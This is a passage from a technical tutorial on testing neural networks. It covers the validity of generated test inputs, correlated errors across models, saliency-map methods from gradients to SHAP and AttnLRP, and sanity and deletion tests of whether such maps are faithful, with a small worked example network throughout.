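They also dispute the comparison between test sets. Altered copies of a few images may look repetitive to a person but produce varied outputs inside a network, while a set of only rare cases may reveal many faults but cover little of the network's ordinary behaviour. They give a counterexample to another of the assumed rankings, using 101 faulty versions of a network that they made by introducing mistakes of the kind developers make. The original test images exposed 44 of these versions, and a set of slightly altered images, which Yuan and colleagues had assumed to be weaker, exposed 46. The difference is small, but it shows that the assumed ranking does not always hold.

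Neuron coverage avoids NLC's formal problems. It never falls as tests are added, does not depend on their order, and cannot exceed 100%. But in the running example it reaches 100% after two tests that reveal nothing, so these properties do not make it a good guide to when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues recommend judging a measure by how it responds as a test set grows and by how well it helps a search find real or deliberately introduced faults.

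### Are the generated inputs valid?

A list of failures may include images that the network did not misclassify. If a generator distorts a handwritten 4 until nobody can read it, the image no longer has a correct label, so the network's answer is not an error. If the distortion turns the 4 into a convincing 9, then "9" is the correct answer, but an oracle that relies on the original label records a failure.

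In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), Riccio and Tonella applied five generators to three image-classification tasks and had 220 people and two automatic checkers judge the generated inputs. The checkers accepted 84% of the inputs as valid, meaning recognisable as the kind of input the network was built for. Some valid inputs did not keep their expected label.

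The automatic checkers agreed with people 78% of the time and did worse on highly detailed images. Such a checker will therefore reject some usable images and accept some that people would reject. Human review is more reliable, but it brings back much of the labelling work that automatic generation was meant to avoid.

Differential testing does not solve this problem, because two networks can give different outputs for a meaningless image as easily as for a clear one, and DeepXplore would save either image. Its lighting and occlusion constraints do not guarantee that a person could still recognise the object.

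### Mistakes that several networks share

DeepXplore cannot detect a mistake if all the networks it compares make it. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because developers usually build and train their networks independently, so shared mistakes are unlikely. In their experiments, however, the three networks for each task had different designs but learned from the same dataset. If a kind of image is missing from that dataset or has the wrong labels, all three networks may learn the same error.

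Assuming that networks' errors are independent has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose each of three networks is wrong on 2% of inputs. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.02³ of inputs, or 8 in a million. If they always fail on the same inputs, all three are wrong on 20,000 in a million. If they also give the same wrong answer each time, comparing their outputs reveals none of these errors.

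Engineers encountered this problem long before deep learning. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and take a majority vote, in the hope that the programs will rarely fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this idea by running 27 programs, which students at two universities had written from the same specification, on a million inputs each. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than independence would predict, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The programs may have failed together because people who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

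Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

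An oracle that uses one model to check another is weaker when both models share an error, because the judge model may accept the wrong answer. Adding more judges with the same error won't help. Retraining on DeepXplore's majority-vote labels can likewise reinforce a mistake that most of the networks share.

### From single failures to described groups

A developer can do more with the statement "the network fails on strongly slanted digits" than with a thousand separate images. It is also a larger claim, because it is a prediction about slanted digits that nobody has tried.

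Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped mislabelled images and checked whether the images in each group fail for the same reason. For each of the ten largest groups from each of two networks, they retrained the network on 85% of the group and tested it on the remaining 15%. Accuracy on the held-out images rose from zero to an average of 66.64% for one network and 69% for the other. On the other groups it rose to only 27.74% and 29.80%, so the groups appear to reflect partly separate causes. But the researchers formed the groups before setting the 15% aside, so this does not test whether a group can predict failures on new images. The groups also come without descriptions. Other methods group failures by their saliency maps.

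With *DeepHyperion*, a 2021 tool by Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, a tester chooses features of the input that people can understand, such as the brightness and slant of a digit or the sharpness of the bends in a road. The tool divides the range of each feature into intervals, which together form a grid called a feature map. An evolutionary search creates inputs, places each in the matching cell and, for each cell, keeps the input that comes closest to making the network fail. The finished map shows the combinations of features where the search found failures.

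A failing cell contains at least one failing input, but the map doesn't show how often other inputs in that cell fail. If a cell has no recorded failures, the search may have missed them. The map also won't reveal a fault that depends on a feature it leaves out, such as stroke thickness in a map of brightness and slant.

For the running example, we could describe each input by the difference x1 − x2 and the sum x1 + x2. Four of the failures found so far are:

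| Input | Difference | Sum | Difference ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | 7 | 0.14 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| (2.3, 1.7) | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| (6.5, 3.5) | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

The network handles (3, 1) correctly, where the ratio of the difference to the sum is 0.5. A tester might therefore guess that the network fails when the difference is positive but less than a third of the sum. A new input in this group, (5, 4), does fail. It gives N11 = 1 and N12 = 9, so N21 = 0, N22 = 0.4 and the network assigns label 2. But (6.9, 3.1) also fails, with a tie, although its ratio is 0.38. The tester correctly predicted a failure inside the group, but could only discover that the group was too small by trying inputs outside it.

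Other programs look for weak groups in data that the tester already has. *Domino*, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a model trained to match images with text. Domino groups images with similar content and similar errors, then looks for a phrase that describes each group. The researchers tested it in 1,235 settings where they already knew which group was weak. It found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its descriptions gave the group's exact name in 35% of settings. Programs of this kind cannot find a weak group that has no examples in the data.

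A convincing description still needs a test on new inputs, because several descriptions may fit the same few images. A group of misclassified photographs might all show cyclists at dusk, and the cause could be the cyclists, the poor light or the combination. A tester can collect new photographs of cyclists in daylight and of other road users at dusk, and compare the failure rates. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 participants 40 groups of images from two discovery programs and asked where an object-detection network performed badly. The programs gave some benefit over a simple baseline, but the participants had difficulty turning groups of images into hypotheses.

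## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency map can suggest whether the bicycle, the rider or the dark background led a network to misclassify a photograph of a cyclist at dusk. However, the methods for computing these maps define influence differently, and they can disagree about which input matters most even when the network has only two.

The table gives the scores from seven methods for the running example at (3, 1), where y1 is 0.2. A forward pass is one run of the network on an input. A backward pass works back from an output through the layers and gives the gradient for all inputs at once.

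| Method | What the score measures | x1 | x2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny increase, per unit | 0.3 | −0.7 | One backward pass |
| Gradient times input | Estimated loss if the input became 0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in y1 from (0, 0) to (3, 1) | 0.9 | −0.7 | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Share of y1 passed back through the neurons | 0.9 | −0.7 | One backward pass |
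| Occlusion | Actual loss when the input becomes 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | One forward pass per part |
| LIME | Weight in a simple model fitted to altered copies | 0.5 | −0.5 | Thousands of forward passes |
| SHAP | Average effect of adding the input, over all orders | 0.6 | −0.4 | Up to 2^n forward passes for n parts |

x1 scores higher in four rows and x2 in two, and they tie under LIME. All seven rows are correct because each measures something different.

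### Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed using the gradient of a label's score as a saliency map. For a colour photograph, each pixel's value is the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels:

M(i, j) = max over channels c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

Here S is the label's score and I is the image. The map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. The map uses absolute values, so for (3, 1) it would show 0.3 and 0.7, and a viewer could not tell that raising x2 lowers the score.

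Simonyan and colleagues take the gradient of a label's pre-softmax score. The label's softmax output can also rise because the other labels' scores fall, so its gradient mixes evidence for that label with evidence against the others.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the input, so it can be misleading where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and the output has risen to 1. In the running example, every neuron is off at (−1, 0), so the gradient is (0, 0) and the map is blank. The map is accurate, since no small change to either input affects y1 there.

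Multiplying each gradient by its input gives a different score, which estimates how much the output would fall if that input became zero, assuming the gradient stays constant. At (3, 1) the scores are 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 and 1 × (−0.7) = −0.7. They add up to 0.2, which is y1. The scores always add up to the output in the running example because it has no biases. An input of zero always gets a score of zero, however strongly the output would respond to a change in it.

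### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by measuring the gradient along a whole path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

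IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in f.

The exact attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and comparing the attributions' total with F(x) − F(x′) provides a check on the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the two within 5% of each other, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

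For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (1, −2), the path is (1 + 2α, −2 + 3α). During the first fifth of the path N12 is off and the gradient is (0.5, −0.5). For the rest, N12 is on and the gradient is (0.3, −0.7). The average is therefore 0.2 × (0.5, −0.5) + 0.8 × (0.3, −0.7) = (0.34, −0.66). Multiplying by the distances moved, 2 and 3, gives (0.68, −1.98). Other baselines give other attributions:

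| Baseline | y1 at the baseline | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.90 | −0.70 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.53 | −0.33 | 0.2 |
| (1, −2) | 1.5 | 0.68 | −1.98 | −1.3 |

With (1, −2) as the baseline, the scores account for y1 being 1.3 lower at (3, 1) than at (1, −2). With (0, 0) as the baseline, they account for y1 being 0.2 above zero at (3, 1). The input ranked first is x1 with one baseline and x2 with the other.

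Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions account for the output itself. Both (0, 0) and (−1, 0) meet this condition but give different results, so the condition alone does not determine the baseline. The researchers also want the baseline to contain no signal, because an image that someone has subtly altered to get a zero score could leave traces in the map. A black image satisfies both conditions for many object classifiers. But a black pixel then has the same value in the input and the baseline, so its attribution is zero even if the network recognises a black cat partly by its colour.

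The straight-line path is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explores others. These paths keep completeness but may give different scores to two inputs that play identical roles. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that requiring equal scores for such inputs leaves only the straight line. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of conditions. Even with a correct uniqueness proof, the user must still choose the baseline.

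### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the output as a quantity to share out, one layer at a time. If neuron k has relevance R_k, each neuron i that feeds it receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk

Here a_i is neuron i's output and w_ik is the weight between neurons i and k. The relevance of a neuron that feeds several others is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The total relevance is the same in every layer.

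At (3, 1), N21 receives all of the output's relevance, 0.2, because N22 is off. N11 contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to N21 and N12 contributes −0.2 × 4 = −0.8, so their relevances are 1 and −0.8. N11 is 3 − 1 = 2, so it passes 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. N12 is 3 + 1 = 4, so it passes −0.6 to x1 and −0.2 to x2. The totals are 0.9 for x1 and −0.7 for x2, the same as gradient times input.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that the two methods agree whenever the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the calculation includes the biases. Leaving the biases out can change the result. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two networks that compute the same function in different ways:

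- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

f and g both return 1 at (3, 1). If we leave out the constant −1 when sharing relevance, the inputs receive (1.5, −0.5) in f and (2, −1) in g. If we treat the constant as another input, they receive (3, −1) in both, and the bias receives −1. A user therefore needs to know which version of the rule produced a map.

The basic rule also becomes unstable when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 on a network that models a simple chaotic system, and describes this as a fairly large value that makes the scores smoother. Using 0.1 at every layer of the running example changes the scores from (0.9, −0.7) to about (0.37, −0.30). They now add up to only 0.08,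 so ε has absorbed more than 60% of the output. The same ε would have less effect in a network with larger sums.

Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and they warn that conserving relevance does not by itself make an explanation meaningful. In one of their examples, total relevance is conserved, but every input's relevance has the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count as evidence against it.

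### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers have convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responds at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the feature maps of the last convolutional layer to find the regions that support a label. The method computes one weight for each feature map and then adds up the weighted maps:

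- α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A^k_ij
- L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k)

The weight α_k is the gradient of y, the label's score before the softmax, with respect to feature map A^k, averaged over the map's Z positions.

The running example has no spatial layout, so this one uses an image with only a left and a right half. One feature map has the values (4, 1) and a weight of 0.5, and another has the values (0, 3) and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 2 on the left and 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 on the right. The final ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the saliency map highlights the left half and omits the evidence against the label on the right.

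Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its map is coarse, at 14 by 14 cells for two widely used networks, and software enlarges it to cover the image. For a photograph of a cat, the map can show that the network's score depends on the region containing the cat, but not whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues add detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map. Using an earlier layer works poorly as a substitute, because those maps distinguished less well between labels in their tests.

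### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time, runs the network again and records how much the score changes, so it needs no gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to find the parts of a scene that matter for classification. In the running example, replacing x1 = 3 with 0 lowers y1 from 0.2 to −0.1, a loss of 0.3. Gradient times input predicted a loss of 0.9 because it doesn't account for neurons switching on and off as x1 changes. Replacing x2 = 1 with 0 raises y1 to 0.9, so x2 scores −0.7. These scores match the gradient, (0.3, −0.7), only by coincidence.

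Covering each patch of a 14-by-14 grid in turn takes 196 extra forward passes per image. The resulting map depends on the patch size and on what covers the patch. A black rectangle in the middle of a road also changes the scene, so the network may respond to the rectangle itself.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove several parts at once. Their method, LIME, divides an image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches greyed out, and records the network's output for each copy. It then fits a simple model g that predicts the output from which patches remain, by minimising

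Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The network's output is f, z is an altered copy of the image, and z′ records which patches z keeps. The weight π is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω penalises complicated models. The model g is usually linear, and its coefficients are the saliency scores.

With two inputs and zero as the replacement value, there are only four copies. The outputs are 0.2 for (3, 1), 0.9 for (3, 0), −0.1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). If we halve a copy's weight for each input removed, the best linear model is 0.27 + 0.5·z1 − 0.5·z2, where z1 and z2 are 1 for inputs that remain. If all four copies have equal weight, it is 0.15 + 0.6·z1 − 0.4·z2, and the coefficients are no longer equal in size. At (3, 1), the models predict 0.27 and 0.35, while the true output is 0.2.

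Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a large classifier's decision took about ten minutes per image on 2016 hardware. They also noted that some behaviour cannot be explained by patches. For example, if a network labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no single patch is responsible.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each causes:

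φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, S ranges over the sets of inputs that leave out input i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. In the running example, adding x1 first raises y1 from 0 to 0.9, while adding it after x2 raises y1 from −0.1 to 0.2. These increases of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6. Adding x2 changes y1 by −0.1 if x2 comes first and by −0.7 if it comes after x1, which average −0.4.

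Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the output, missing inputs must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the network changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof does not determine v, so it has to be chosen separately. SHAP defines v(S) as the average output over examples that share the known values, but common approximations assume that inputs vary independently. For photographs, these approximations can combine pieces that never occur together.

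The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so practical versions use a sample of them. One such version, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights chosen to recover Shapley values.

SHAP and integrated gradients can give different attributions even for simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is always the smaller value along the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley value assigns 0.5 to each input. They concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

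### Why a map may not hold at another input

As Gopinath and colleagues prove, all inputs with the same activation pattern share one linear function, and hence one gradient. The running example's six patterns therefore give every gradient map it can produce:

| Example input | Neurons on | Gradient of y1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | N11, N21 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (3, 1) | N11, N12, N21 | (0.3, −0.7) |
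| (6.5, 3.5) | N11, N12 | (0, 0) |
| (4, 3) | N11, N12, N22 | (0.4, −0.6) |
| (0, 1) | N12, N22 | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| (−1, 0) | none | (0, 0) |

The map at (3, 1) is correct, but it describes only one of the six patterns. Raising x1 helps label 1 there but hurts it at (0, 1), so a tester who saw only the first map might wrongly conclude that raising x1 always helps. Methods that measure the effect of larger changes, such as occlusion, also start from one particular input and can give different results at another.

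Researchers sometimes average maps over many inputs to describe a network as a whole. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) averages the absolute relevance of each variable for a forecasting network. An average depends on the inputs chosen and can hide differences between them. The average gradient for x1 across (3, 1) and (0, 1) is 0.1, which is not the gradient at either input.

### Attention weights in language models

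Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers combine information from different tokens:

A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d), O = A·V

The network computes the queries Q, keys K and values V from the tokens. Each key has length d. Each row of A contains the attention weights for one token. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much of every token's value goes into the output O.

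These weights can be read as a saliency map without extra computation, but researchers disagree about how much they explain. The network does use them, and attention maps can outline the objects in an image. However, a large weight on a small value may contribute little. If two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with less attention contributes more.

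Sundararajan and colleagues object that a token can influence the output by routes other than attention. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add that attention weights are not specific to one output. A model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, but its attention weights are the same whichever word we want to explain. Attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers, has the same problem. Gradient-weighted versions avoid it because the gradient is computed for a chosen output.

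### Relevance propagation through attention

AttnLRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to the operations in a transformer. In the product A·V, the attention weights and the values both depend on the input, so the method splits the relevance of each product equally between the weight and the value. In the two-token example, the second token contributes 0.5, so its attention weight and its value each receive 0.25. The method then propagates the attention weight's share back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

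For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues use a linear approximation:

R_i(in) = x_i · (R_i(out) − s_i · Σ_j R_j(out))

Here x_i is an input to the softmax and s_i is the corresponding output. The approximation includes a constant that absorbs some relevance. AttnLRP justifies this on the grounds that a softmax with N inputs returns 1/N for each even when all its inputs are zero. In normalisation layers, which rescale a token's numbers, a similar approximation would lose almost all the relevance, so AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged.

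Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on the 2023 language model LLaMa 2-7b. They replaced tokens in order from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area means the relevance scores better separated tokens that mattered from tokens that did not.

| Method | Film reviews | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
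| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Earlier relevance propagation | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention rollout did worse than random scores, while the gradient-weighted version came close to AttnLRP on Wikipedia text. Attention weights therefore seem to contain useful information, but not enough on their own to explain an output. The team that developed AttnLRP ran these tests. The tests also replace tokens, which produces unusual text on which a model may behave differently.

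AttnLRP also scores the neurons inside a model. Phi-1.5, a small model, completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron that responds to text about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and amplified another associated with sweets, and the model then placed the bears in a candy store. This intervention is better evidence than a map alone, although it covers one prompt and changes two neurons at once.

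Recent work has concentrated on making relevance propagation easier to apply to new network designs. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes a program that follows the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps for computing gradients, so it does not need a separate version for each type of network. AttnLRP's developers are still actively developing its software library, LXT. Different calculations can still go by the same method name. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers applied the rules inside attention blocks but not in feed-forward blocks, the other main component.

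### Tokens and parts of a prompt

An embedding may contain thousands of numbers, so a method such as integrated gradients first assigns a score to each number, then adds the scores to get one for the token. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of zeros as the baseline. It doesn't correspond to any real word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

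They applied this to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question needs. The phrase "how many" pushed the prediction towards a number, as expected, but the name "charles" pushed it towards a yes-or-no answer. They also explained a translation network's output one token at a time, and found that the German "und" depended mostly on the English "and". A language model also makes a separate prediction for each token it writes, so a 200-token answer has 200 maps, and a user must decide which to examine or how to combine them.

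Removing tokens one at a time from a 10,000-token prompt takes 10,000 forward passes. The memory-saving form of AttnLRP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for a prompt of any length, although each pass takes longer on a longer prompt.

Users often care about larger parts of a prompt, such as an instruction or one of several attached documents. They can add up the scores of the tokens in each part, or remove the whole part and run the model again. With ten parts, computing exact Shapley values means running the model on 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of parts, which may be feasible.

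Occlusion and the Shapley value can give different scores when parts of the input contain the same information. Suppose two documents contain the same fact, and the model answers correctly if it has either one. Removing one document doesn't change the answer, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value gives each document half the credit. A user who saw only the occlusion scores might delete both documents, which would remove the fact the model needed.

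## Whether saliency maps reflect what the network computes

A saliency map helps us study a network only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network computes rather than what looks plausible to people. A map that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog looks convincing even if the network relied on the grass. Nobody has a known correct map to compare it with. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who already knew which inputs mattered would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, by changing the network or the input and checking whether the map changes as it should.

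### Randomising the network

The best-known tests are two "sanity checks" that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. In the first, the tester computes a map for a trained network, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same image. The tester then randomises the remaining layers one by one, until no learned weights are left. If the map still looks the same at the end, it cannot depend on what the network learned.

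In the second test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Because these labels have nothing to do with the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. Its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Guided Grad-CAM uses it to add detail to a Grad-CAM map.

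The running example shows how guided backpropagation can miss a change in the weights. N11 feeds N21 with a weight of 0.5 and N12 feeds it with a weight of −0.2, and the gradient of y1 at (3, 1) is (0.3, −0.7). Guided backpropagation discards N12's negative contribution, which leaves 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5). Changing N12's weight from −0.2 to −0.05 raises y1 from 0.2 to 0.8 and changes the gradient to (0.45, −0.55), but the guided map stays at (0.5, −0.5).

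Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. People may accept such a map as an explanation because they expect to see the outline of the object. Even an untrained convolutional network can produce a map that shows outlines. In a uniform patch of sky, neighbouring neurons that apply the same filter are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At an edge, some are on and others are off, so the edge appears in the map.

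Integrated gradients and gradient times input also kept the outlines of the image after randomisation. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues attribute this to multiplying by the input, which doesn't depend on the weights. When they left out that step, the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation fell by almost half.

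The results were different for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, and the integrated gradients scores changed almost completely, with or without the multiplication. Embeddings have no visible outlines to preserve, and adding up the scores within each token lets positive and negative values cancel. They used only about ten examples, but the experiment shows that a method can fail the test on images and pass it on text.

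### Objections and revised tests

Randomising the upper layers may change a network less than one would expect. In the running example, y1 is N21 − N22, so the output layer has weights of 1 and −1. Suppose we replace these with −0.8 and 0.5, and then also replace the second layer with N21 = ReLU(0.4·N11 + 0.1·N12) and N22 = ReLU(0.3·N11 − 0.6·N12). The table gives the gradient at (3, 1) at each stage. The last column drops the signs and rescales the values, as programs often do before drawing a map.

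| Layers replaced | Gradient of y1 | Map without signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.3, −0.7) | (0.43, 1) |
| Output layer | (−0.24, 0.56) | (0.43, 1) |
| Output and second layers | (−0.4, 0.24) | (1, 0.6) |

Replacing the output layer reverses the effect of both inputs, but the map without signs stays the same. A tester who saw only that map would wrongly conclude that the gradient doesn't depend on the output layer. Integrated gradients failed the original test partly because the signs were dropped, and passed in a later experiment that kept them.

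In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that a faithful map should often stay partly the same when a network's upper layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it either, so the patch should be dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its label scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones.

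They also object to the structural similarity index, the usual measure for comparing two maps. For maps A and B, one factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. The test then awards its best score to a map that contains no information. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are themselves noisy, which may explain part of their success.

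In a separate experiment on 1,000 photographs, Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than gradients and integrated gradients, reversing their order from the randomisation test. Several of these researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, but their argument about noise does not depend on which method one prefers. They recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all.

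Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages the maps from about 50 noisy copies of the input, which removes much of the noise, and randomises the network from the input layer upwards. Their efficient version compares only the trained network with a fully random one. It measures how disordered each map is by its entropy:

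ξ = −Σ p_i · log p_i

Here the tester divides the range of scores into intervals, and p_i is the share of the map's scores in interval i. The test measures the relative rise in entropy, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained, which should be large for a faithful method.

These changes altered the rankings considerably. Guided backpropagation now ranked above plain gradients. Every method responded to randomisation to some extent, and so passed in the yes-or-no sense, but none came close to the ideal score. In some settings, Grad-CAM and a form of relevance propagation ranked slightly below random scores. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the original and revised versions all scored between 0.52 and 0.74. A method's rank in any of these tests is therefore weak evidence of its faithfulness.

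### Removing what the map highlights

The test of AttnLRP on language models was a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked parts of an input to see how far the network's output falls. However, the tester has to put something in their place. At (3, 1), where y1 is 0.2, integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) rank x1 first, while the size of the gradient ranks x2 first. Which ranking wins depends on the replacement value:

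| Replacement value | y1 after replacing x1 | y1 after replacing x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

If the tester replaces a removed input with 0, removing x1 lowers the score and removing x2 raises it, so the test favors integrated gradients. If the replacement value is 5, the test favors the gradient. Testers face the same choice with photographs, where they may use black, grey or blurred patches. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, adds that results depend on the size of the patches and on whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted label or the correct one.

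Deletion also creates images unlike any in the training data. Hooker and colleagues tested an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images with 90% of their pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the first network's fall in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

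The ROAR test, short for "remove and retrain", checks whether a saliency map finds informative pixels. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image, and trains a new network from random weights. The tester then repeats the process with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels. If the maps find informative pixels, accuracy should fall faster than it does when random pixels are replaced.

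To check the test, Hooker and colleagues made a dataset with sixteen inputs, of which only four carried information about the label, and a ranking that wrongly put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed in that order, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until the twelve useless inputs were gone.

On three large sets of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. Two methods that combine maps from many noisy copies of an image did far better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the unsquared scores. SmoothGrad, a popular method that averages the scores without squaring them, did worse than a single map.

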